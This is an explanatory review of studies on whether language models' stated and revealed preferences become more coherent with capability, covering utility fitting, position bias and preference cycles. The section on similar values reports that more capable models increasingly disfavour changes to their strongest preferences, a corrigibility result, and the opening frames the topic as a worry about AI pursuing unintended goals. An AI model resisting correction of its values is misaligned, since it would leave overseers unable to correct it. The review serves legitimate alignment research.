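# Evidence on whether AI preferences become more coherent with scale and capability

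## What coherent preferences are and how they are measured in language models

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. People can ask such an assistant which of two things it would prefer. The model's preference coherence is the degree to which its answers to many such questions are consistent with one another. Researchers have compared this coherence across models of different sizes and abilities to find out whether it rises as models improve.

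The question comes from a long-standing worry that a very capable AI system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system would also have to keep working towards that goal over a long time. Some people expect capable systems to do this because of coherence arguments. The standard example appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. The person then has an apple again, but three fewer pennies. An agent that can lose money this way has a reason to make its preferences consistent, so perhaps capable agents will end up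 with coherent preferences.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the money-losing stories do not amount to a theorem, because they rest on substantive assumptions that might well be false. AI Impacts concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, possibly too weak to matter. This pressure works on an agent that already has preferences, can notice the loop in them and is able to change. Coherence also does not amount to having a goal in the ordinary sense, since any behaviour, even twitching on the ground, is the best possible on a scale of value that ranks it highest. So a finding that coherence rises with capability would not show by itself that models are acquiring goals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue more practically that nobody can trust a system whose choice in one situation is no guide to its choice in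 the next.

Two results seem to conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the choices of larger models fit a single scale of value better than those of smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors vary more from run to run the longer the models work, and that increasing model size does not reliably reduce this variation. Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the second paper, had earlier proposed the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently (2023).

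### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

In these experiments a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Nobody needs to assume that the model feels anything.

Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a view, but having no view on how two options compare violates completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, many philosophers think a rational agent may lack such a view. Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent who instead prefers C to A has a preference cycle.

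If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, we can give every option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. This assignment is called a utility function. A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, makes it impossible because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 300, 20 and 1.

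### Forced choice

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by making it choose between options. For example, Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world to a model, Option A and Option B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. The options ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.

A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preference because the model draws each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so its answer can change when the question is repeated. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model each prompt ten times. They also swapped the options, so that the text under A moved to B, and pooled the answers from both orders. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse 9 times out of 10 when the kayak is listed first, and 5 times out of 10 when it is listed second. It has picked the kayak 14 times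 out of 20, so the estimated probability that it chooses the kayak is 0.7.

Ajayi and colleagues also ran ten trials with the options in each order, but they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples its answers, to zero. At that setting a model should nearly always give its most likely answer, so the repeats add little, and most of the variation left in the pooled figure comes from the order of the options.

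Once researchers have a probability for each pair, they can count cycles, or fit a utility function that allows for random noise and see how well it predicts the choices. Ajayi and colleagues repeat a warning common among philosophers, that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. In their view, the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases.

All of this can concern stated preferences, which are what a model says it prefers when nothing follows from the answer. A revealed preference is what it chooses when it must act on the choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. The researchers cut the output short on long assignments to save money, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose. Under the paper's strict definition, a model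 that is told it controls a runaway trolley and asked whether it would change the track is still giving a stated preference, because the trolley isn't real.

### Position bias

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of its content. This is called position bias, and it can be large. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published estimates of it for 20 models choosing between work tasks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option at odds of 257 to 1, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second at about 40 to 1. Models that reason before they answer had much less bias, on average the equivalent of less than 2 to 1, compared with roughly 11 to 1 for models that did not.

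If a model always picks the first option, its apparent preferences depend on how the experimenter orders the options. If the experimenter always lists A before B, B before C and A before C, the model appears to have a perfectly consistent ranking. If the order is random and each question comes up once, its answers look random. If the experimenter asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, every option wins exactly half the time, and the model looks indifferent between them.

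Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A" is often indifferent between the two options. When they offered GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. So the model always answered "A" only when the options were close in value. They also found that averaging over the two orders made utility functions fit much better across many models.

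An experiment on financial choices supports the same conclusion. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave models pairs of options that differed in risk and expected return. When one option was plainly better, the order of the options didn't decide any of the 1,260 comparisons. Order had more influence as the models' preferences got weaker.

Tie-breaking alone cannot explain Llama 3.3 70B's odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option, though, and with a bias that strong, averaging over the two orders can hide a real preference. Suppose a language model with the same bias prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1. In the statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted, the two sets of odds multiply, so the language model picks A 99.9% of the time when A comes first and about 1.2% of the time when A comes second. The average is 50.5%, which looks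 almost like indifference. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem when they score preferences by estimating the effect of position separately. When they count cycles, they leave the effect in, because they consider choices that depend on position incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues would call many of the same choices indifference, so the two groups can disagree about how coherent identical answers are.

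Models can also favour a label such as "A", which looks the same as favouring the first option when A always comes first. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites evidence that the label has the stronger effect. Swapping the options balances out both biases but doesn't separate them. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave the options random made-up labels and used four wordings of each question and both option orders.

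### Counting cycles

Suppose the pooled answers for three gifts come out like this:

| Pair | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak against horse | Kayak wins 14 of 20 | 0.7 |
| Horse against parrot | Horse wins 14 of 20 | 0.7 |
| Parrot against kayak | Parrot wins 12 of 20 | 0.6 |

The model prefers the kayak to the horse, the horse to the parrot and the parrot to the kayak, based on the majority choice in each row. No utility function can reproduce this cycle.

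One can also calculate how often three single answers, one for each pair, would form a cycle. A cycle can run in either direction, so the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 for one direction plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 for the other, or 33%.

If coin flips decided the answers instead of the model, they would form a cycle 25% of the time. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight equally likely combinations. Six of these match the six possible orders of three options, and the other two are cycles.

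A model that chooses at random may be perfectly coherent, because it may be indifferent between all three gifts. Indifference violates neither completeness nor transitivity, but counting cycles makes the model look badly inconsistent.

Weak preferences can also produce cycles. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, and picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time when choosing between A and B or between B and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common formula that converts differences in score into odds, it will pick A over C 69% of the time, and asking about each pair once will produce a cycle 22% of the time. If the 60% rises to 90%, cycles occur only 2% of the time. The ranking is the same in both cases, and a utility function with noise fits both exactly, but the preferences are stronger in the second. If large models produce fewer cycles than small ones, they could therefore be more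 consistent or just have stronger preferences.

Some preference cycles clearly reflect more than random choice. Chawla and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, whom to sacrifice in a scenario with a runaway car. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

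### Three things called coherence

So far, coherence has meant preference coherence, or choices that fit together. Hägele and colleagues instead measure what they call error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. They calculate it by running the model on the same task many times, and it is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

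Using the word "coherence" in different senses has caused much confusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that under the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is extremely coherent. In reply, a researcher on the paper acknowledged the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

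Neither measurement directly captures whether a model steadily pursues one aim through a long task, which is the kind of coherence that matters most to the worry about AI risk. A model might rank hundreds of outcomes without a cycle and still lose track of its aim halfway through a long programming job. Another might pursue the same aim on every run but fail differently each time because of chance errors. Mazeika and colleagues studied choices between outcomes and Hägele and colleagues studied the make-up of errors, so both sets of findings could be correct.

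### Scale, capability, post-training and reasoning

"Bigger models are more coherent" can also mean several things. Scale is a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or by the computation used to train it. Capability is how well the model does on tests of ability. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By 2026 many models scored near the top of MMLU, and Wang and colleagues switched to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score from an independent testing firm. Scale and capability used to rise together, but across model families they no longer reliably do. Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion parameters, scores 14 on the Intelligence Index, while the newer Qwen3.5 27B, with 27 billion, scores 37.

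Post-training is another possible explanation. Newer models have usually had more of it, and it could make answers more uniform regardless of the model's size. Researchers could isolate its effect by comparing assistants with the base models they were built from. Wang and colleagues had no access to those base models and say they cannot tell which preferences come from which stage of training.

Capability can also be confounded with the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. In the same set of 20 models, the six with the lowest capability scores all answered without reasoning, and the six with the highest could all reason first, so a trend across the whole set cannot separate the two effects. Ajayi and colleagues used a better design for separating them, testing three sizes of one model, GPT-5.4, each with reasoning switched on and off.

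"More reasoning" can mean that a user raises a model's thinking budget, or that a model happens to think longer about one question than another. In the second case, the question that gets more thinking is often harder, so a simple comparison of long and short answers mixes up the effect of thinking with the effect of difficulty.

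## The 2025 finding that preferences become more utility-like with scale

The main evidence that preferences become more coherent as models improve comes from *Utility Engineering*, a paper released in February 2025 by a team led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted a revised version later that year. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that AI assistants have value systems, in the sense that a single utility function predicts most of an assistant's choices, and that the predictions are better for more capable models. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

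### How the experiment worked

The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some are about "you": you receive a horse, become a fry cook at McDonald's, or spend three hours translating legal documents. Others are about the world: an asteroid devastates the Earth, interest rates rise by 2%, or Japan grants citizenship to a group of AIs. Placing such different events on a single scale of value leaves plenty of room for inconsistency.

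According to the main text, the team tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. (An appendix lists 33 models, 28 of them open, and doesn't explain the difference.) The open models range from half a billion parameters (Qwen2.5 0.5B) to 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B). The proprietary ones are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All the models tested are chat assistants, so the experiment has no base models for comparison.

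Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers from each model. The researchers instead asked about 8,965 pairs, or 7%, and chose them adaptively. They began with random pairs, arranged so that every outcome appeared in two comparisons, and fitted provisional scores. They then repeatedly chose a batch of 500 pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far, asked about them, and fitted the scores again. If an asteroid strike already scores far below a kayak, asking the model to choose between them adds little, but the choice between a kayak and a horse may still be uncertain. A good sorting algorithm also skips most pairs, and can sort 500 items with at most about 4,500 comparisons if every answer is reliable. The researchers allowed themselves twice that because the model's answers are noisy.

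### The Thurstone model

Mazeika and colleagues turned choices into scores using a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In this model, each time the language model compares two outcomes, the utility of each outcome is drawn from its own bell curve, and the language model chooses the outcome with the higher draw. The curve for outcome x has a mean μ(x), which is how much the language model values x on average, and a variance σ²(x), which is how much that value fluctuates.

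The chance that x beats y follows in three steps:

1. Outcome x wins when the difference between the two draws, U(x) − U(y), is above zero.
2. If the draws are independent, this difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y), and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y), because independent fluctuations add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other.
3. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, tells us how many standard deviations the average difference lies above zero. The function Φ, which statisticians tabulate for the standard bell curve, converts that number into a probability.

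The result is

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Suppose a horse has mean utility 1.0, a kayak has mean utility 0.2, and both have variance 0.5. The means differ by 0.8, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the model picks the horse with probability Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. If both variances were 2, the standard deviation would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.4), or about 0.66, even though the means are the same.

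A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones. With 500 outcomes, it fits 1,000 numbers.

The formula gives x more than a 50% chance of being preferred exactly when x has the higher mean. A fitted Thurstone model therefore always implies a ranking and cannot predict a preference cycle. Every cycle in the answers makes the fit worse, so a good fit is evidence of coherence.

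### Predicting choices outside the fit

A utility function with 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit some of the chance patterns in its data, so the researchers held out some randomly chosen pairs and used the fitted scores to predict the model's choices on those pairs. They counted a prediction as correct if the model more often picked the outcome with the higher mean. They call the share of correct predictions the utility model accuracy.

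Say a kayak and a government shutdown are one of these held-out pairs. The kayak's score comes from its comparisons with other things, perhaps a horse and a cloud storage account, and the shutdown's score comes from a different set. The prediction can succeed reliably only if the model values the kayak in roughly the same way whatever it is compared with. If the model judged each pair by considerations specific to that pair, its earlier choices would not help predict this one.

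The accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o. It was 50.3% for a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" at random, so the method doesn't find order in random answers.

The 92% includes some easy predictions, such as that a model prefers $500,000 to an asteroid strike, because two outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often be far apart in value. Also, every outcome in a held-out pair has already appeared in other comparisons, in the same format. The test shows that a ranking carries over to new pairings of familiar outcomes, but not that it carries over to new outcomes or new kinds of decision. Models show less coherence in stricter tests from 2026.

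A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because accuracy near 50% can have two causes. The model may have strong but circular preferences, or hardly any preferences at all. In the second case, the majority among 20 answers is random, so no method could predict it. A small model that always answers "A" has the same problem because its pooled answers are all ties. So when accuracy rises with capability, some of the rise may come from models acquiring definite preferences, or learning to express them in this format, rather than from their preferences becoming less contradictory.

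### How the measures change with capability

The researchers plotted each measure against the models' scores on MMLU. The table gives the correlations, where 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithmic scale) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
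| Error in valuing gambles with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing gambles with unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing states as means to an end | −0.56 |
| Free-form answers that match the highest utility | 0.87 |
| Spread of utilities among similarly capable models | −0.98 |
| Acceptance of changes to the model's own values | −0.64 |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser, which scores above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly ten and ten. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. This sign is imperfect because indifference lowers confidence without violating completeness. They acknowledge that a model could be decisive and still have incoherent preferences.

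The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the model's preferences among them formed a loop. They report that this probability falls below 1% in the largest models, but it isn't that low in every leading model. GPT-4o's figure is −1.61 on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10, as it is in their plot.

The absolute values are less certain than the trend. The paper cites an appendix for the calculation, but the appendix doesn't contain it. By the same measure, the random chooser produces cycles 33% of the time, but three fair coin flips would produce them 25% of the time, so the measure may not be a simple count of cycles among single answers.

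Cycles are also closely linked to confidence, because weak preferences produce cycles even when the underlying ranking is consistent. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5% is close to the 2% expected from a model that picks the better of two neighbouring options 90% of the time, so its cycles could be noise around a single ranking. The fall in cycles from small models to large ones may likewise just reflect the rise in confidence.

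### Wording, order and persona

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on superficial features of the questions, which would have weakened the case that the models have a value system. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and odd capitals, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference to the average utilities, with correlations above 0.99.

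In another check, they placed the preference questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. They tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten checkpoints as this material grew. The utilities barely changed, which shows that the stated ranking is stable even when the prompt contains a lot of unrelated text.

The checks cover only two models, both fairly capable, so they cannot show whether robustness increases with scale. This matters because a small model's ranking could change with every rewording, and the main experiment, which uses a single wording, would not detect that incoherence.

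Order effects, which the researchers interpret as indifference, can run in opposite directions in different models. Among pairs where confidence was below 70%, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers report that these effects become rarer in larger models as confidence rises.

Telling a model to answer as someone else changes its utilities much more than rewording the question does. When a model was told to answer as particular American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The coherent ranking in the main experiment is the default assistant's, and the same network can produce quite different rankings.

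### Utilities inside the network

The researchers used linear probes to look for the utility function inside the model, because finding it there would suggest that it is more than a convenient summary of the model's answers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity.

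The team gave each model one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict that outcome's Thurstone mean and variance from the activations. They then tested how well these predictions accounted for the model's choices between pairs. Accuracy was near chance for the smaller models. It rose across three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and in larger models it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to choices. Predictions also improved in later layers.

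The result for large models is significant because the model is given only one outcome while it produces these activations, so they contain something close to the outcome's utility before there is any alternative to compare it with. This fits better with a model that assigns values to outcomes and then compares them than with one that improvises an answer to each pair. It doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it chooses. The probe could be detecting how good or bad most people would consider an event, which a model trained on a lot of text will also have learned.

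We can learn less from the probes' failure in small models. The researchers trained each model's probe on utilities fitted to that model's own answers, so if the answers are mostly noise, the probe has nothing real to predict. We would expect poor probe accuracy whether a small model had no values or had values that the A-or-B questions failed to bring out.

### Gambles

A ranking of outcomes does not determine how an agent values gambles over them. In decision theory, the standard requirement is that an agent value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. This is called the expected utility property, and an agent that chooses this way is an expected utility maximizer.

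Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utility for a gamble equals the average of its utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They added gambles to the list of outcomes and measured the gambles' utilities from the model's choices. For example, if a model's utility is 0.2 for $100 and −1.0 for $0, a gamble with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of −0.4. If the model's choices put the gamble at 0.1, the error is 0.5. The average error was smaller in more capable models.

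This test is demanding because it depends on the distances between scores, not just their order. Stretching the scores can preserve their order while changing their averages. The distances here come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, and nothing guarantees that they will also predict how the model values risk. If they do, that is evidence that the scores measure something.

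The researchers also tested gambles without stated probabilities. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election is a gamble over which Democrat wins. They found that GPT-class and other capable models valued such events at roughly the average of the more specific possibilities. A model cannot do this by putting numbers from the prompt into a formula, so the researchers infer that its utilities draw on its wider knowledge of the world. The correlation with MMLU is weaker here than for gambles with stated probabilities.

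Noise complicates this measure, as it does the others. When a model answers erratically, the utilities of the gamble and of its possible outcomes are both poorly estimated, so the gap between them will tend to be large even if the model makes no systematic error in handling risk.

Another trend in the paper points towards hyperbolic discounting, a familiar kind of inconsistency. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of one month to five years. Exponential discounting reduces the value of future money by the same percentage for each month of waiting, while hyperbolic discounting, which is common in people, reduces it steeply for the first few months and more gently after that. As MMLU scores rose, hyperbolic curves fitted the models' choices better, but exponential curves did not.

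The researchers emphasise that hyperbolic curves give considerable weight to the distant future, but economists also know these curves for producing preference reversals. Suppose an agent divides the value of any payment by 1 plus a tenth of the number of months until it arrives. Offered $1,000 in 12 months or $1,080 in 13, it prefers the $1,080, which it currently values at about $470, compared with $455 for the $1,000. A year later, it prefers the $1,000, which is now available immediately, because the $1,080 is still a month away and worth only $982 to it. Nobody tested whether the models would reverse their choices in this way. If more capable models do discount like this, they are acquiring a human form of inconsistency even as they become more coherent in another respect.

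### Means and ends

An agent with goals should value some things for what they lead to. The researchers tested for this with 20 small scenarios, each with two possible starting states and two possible end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of being promoted and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

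If only the end states matter in themselves, hard work should be worth 0.7 times the value of promotion plus 0.3 times the value of burnout, and not working should be worth 0.2 times the value of promotion plus 0.8 times the value of burnout. The gap in value between the two starting states should therefore be half the gap between the two end states. For each scenario, the researchers found the end-state values that came closest to reproducing all four of the model's utilities, and called the remaining error the instrumentality loss. This loss fell as MMLU scores rose, though the correlation is the weakest in the table.

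The control used unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The loss was much higher and no longer fell with capability. "Utility Engineering" concludes that larger models value some states as means to an end.

The control shows that the scenarios don't fit just any set of probabilities, but how to interpret it depends on whether the models saw the altered numbers, which the paper doesn't make clear. If they did, a model that reasoned about means and ends should have given hard work a lower utility and fitted the altered scenario equally well. If they didn't, the result shows that the utilities match how the world usually works. That could come from reasoning about consequences, or from a simpler tendency to rate behaviour highly when it usually accompanies good results.

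### Free-form answers

All of these tests use choices between two labelled options. To see whether the same utilities predict other behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They separately measured each model's utility for saving each painting. Across these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

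The researchers call this utility maximization and take it as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. The result does show that the utilities are more than a product of the A-or-B format, because a model answering freely could have named the most famous painting, or any other, regardless of its forced choices. Yet even the best models gave an answer other than their highest-utility one in up to four cases out of ten, and the choices were all hypothetical. The experiment shows that two ways of asking about stated preferences agree fairly well, which is weaker than showing that a model will act to bring about what it ranks highest. It did not test, for example, whether a model would work harder for an outcome with a high score.

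### Similar values, and less willingness to change them

More capable models also had more similar utilities. The researchers compared every pair of models and found that agreement rose with MMLU scores, across models from different companies. They suggest this happens because developers train on much of the same text.

The correlation of −0.98 overstates the strength of this trend. Each point averages a model with its four nearest neighbours on MMLU, so neighbouring points share most of their data, which smooths the curve. Noise also contributes to the trend, because two sets of badly measured utilities cannot agree closely even if the underlying values are identical. But the convergence suggests that some of the coherence comes from large models learning roughly the same widely shared view of which events are good and bad, since that view is itself fairly consistent. The resulting rankings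 are still coherent, but it would be misleading to picture each model developing goals of its own.

The finding most directly relevant to safety is about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked clearly and described a future in which its preference had flipped. If a model preferred $5,000 to a coffee mug, for example, it would come to prefer the mug in that future. They measured the utility the model assigned to each reversal and correlated it with the strength of the original preference. A strongly negative correlation means that the model particularly dislikes losing its strongest preferences. The correlation became more negative as models' MMLU scores rose.

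We would expect an agent with stable goals to show this pattern, since a future self with different preferences would not pursue what the agent wants now. A less worrying interpretation is that a model that dislikes the idea of reversing its strong preferences is showing good sense, because many of those in the list are ones any decent person would hold, such as preferring a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. The researchers say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

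### Size or training?

In the paper's headline claim, "with scale" means "with a higher MMLU score", which can be a poor guide to a model's size. In the researchers' ordering of models by MMLU, Llama 2 13B ranks below Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer model with about a ninth as many parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B ranks above Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size. A higher score can reflect more parameters, better data, more computation or better post-training, any of which might make answers more consistent.

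The researchers pool all the model families in the correlations they report. Comparing models within one family would help isolate the effect of scale. The list includes seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which share a design and a generation. But comparing them would not show how much of the trend existed before post-training, because the researchers tested only the chat versions.

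Another experiment in the same paper shows that a short round of training can substantially change a model's preferences without changing its size. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play American citizens with varied backgrounds, and collected votes from six of these simulated citizens on each preference question. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes on about 10,000 of the questions. On questions it had not been trained on, its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, the share of its free-form answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

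### Preferences about described states of the world

The prompt presents two options that "describe observations about the state of the world" and has the model choose which implied state it would prefer. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the model's answer will bring about either state. This affects what the results can show, as the paper's most widely noticed figure illustrates.

That figure shows exchange rates between lives. The researchers measured GPT-4o's utility for different numbers of lives from each country and fitted a curve for each country in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number. They then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. If two curves both have a slope of 1 and one lies 2.3 units above the other, the rate is 10 to 1, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. They report that GPT-4o is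 willing to trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

The trade comes from comparing curves fitted to GPT-4o's answers to many short questions about which state of the world sounds preferable. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would recommend sending scarce medicine to Tokyo instead of Chicago, or accept lower safety standards in an American factory, because the experiment included no decisions of that kind. Finding out how GPT-4o would allocate medicine would require giving it that task and varying the patients' nationality.

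Describing outcomes as observations also brings in assumptions that the researchers don't control. In their example, a model that already believes cancer has been cured would learn nothing from news of a cure, so it might give that news a low utility even if it cares about curing cancer. Similarly, a report that people in some country survived a danger implies that the danger existed, which a model may find more surprising for one country than for another. The researchers say they saw little distortion of this kind in practice, but they list it as a limitation, especially for comparing utilities between models.

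All of this is compatible with the finding that the answers are consistent with one another. A model can rank reports about the world very consistently and still use other standards to choose what to do when given a task. Wang and colleagues have since repeated the measurement with tasks that models must begin after choosing.

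## Repeating the test on tasks the models must perform and on their own experiences

People often choose differently once a choice has consequences, and language models might too. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether more capable models have more coherent preferences when they have to do the task they choose.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

The researchers tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both score 57. In one experiment, each model read two questions, chose one by writing "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and then answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and covered nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgements. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To make these,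 the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar writing. In another experiment, models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, and began work on the one they chose.

Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements.

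Experimental economists often give people what they choose, so that they have a reason to choose what they really want. For a language model, the choice affects only which text it writes next, but the choice is still not hypothetical.

To measure coherence, Wang and colleagues counted preference cycles. They sorted the Quora questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and compared questions only within a group, for a total of 900 pairs. They split the GDPval tasks into 20 groups of nine, for 720 pairs. The experiment therefore tests whether a model is consistent about nine or ten options at a time, but not whether it has a single ranking of all 200 questions.

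The researchers also measured preference strength. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each language model's choices and averaged how far the predicted probability for each pair was from 0.5. If the probabilities for two pairs are 0.7 and 0.9, the distances are 0.2 and 0.4, and the strength is 0.3.

On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67) and had stronger preferences (r = 0.51). On GDPval, preference strength also rose with capability (r = 0.55). These three results partly overlap as evidence, because stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even if the underlying ranking is no more consistent. The same is true of the 2025 results.

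The results don't depend on the choice of capability index. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures, including a science exam, a coding index and a leaderboard based on human votes. The correlation with Quora cycles ranged from −0.64 to −0.82. One of the six measures was the model's release date, which at −0.69 predicted cycles about as well as the Intelligence Index did. The trend could therefore come from anything that has changed in newer models, not only their greater ability.

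Aversion to tedium is one preference that grows with capability. The researchers offered each model two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other, and had it complete the version it picked. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and some were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative jobs that required the same amount of text, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the size of the gap was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second result could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

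### How much of the trend is position bias

Wang and colleagues put the two options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices, without correcting for position. This can make a consistent model look inconsistent. A model that ranks A above B above C, and picks the higher-ranked of two neighbouring options 90% of the time, produces cycles only about 2% of the time. If it also had Llama 3.3 70B's bias of 257 to 1 towards the first option, the random order would decide most of its answers. Cycles would appear about 25% of the time, the same rate as coin flips, even though its ranking had not changed.

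To check how much this matters, the researchers excluded every model whose position bias reached 200 Elo points, enough for a model with no preference between two options to pick the favoured position about 76% of the time. On Quora, this removed six models, all of which had answered without reasoning. Among the remaining 14, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models on each measure, fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). This gap between the two measures suggests that a few models with extreme values account for much of the remaining correlation.

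On GDPval, where position bias tends to be larger, the same check removed seven models and left a correlation of only −0.25 (p = 0.42). With all 20 models, correlations between GDPval cycles and the six alternative capability measures ranged from −0.41 to −0.63. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position bias may have inflated the GDPval trend.

That doesn't show that the trend was entirely an artefact. The GDPval analysis excludes four of the six weakest models, which narrows the range of capability and makes any trend harder to detect. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the remaining data are compatible with both a strong trend and no trend.

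The researchers nevertheless prefer the results for all 20 models, since they count cycles caused by position bias as real incoherence. This is reasonable if the question is whether people can rely on a model's choices. A trader could easily exploit a model that always picks the first option by listing the swap first and "keep what you have" second, and collecting a penny for each swap.

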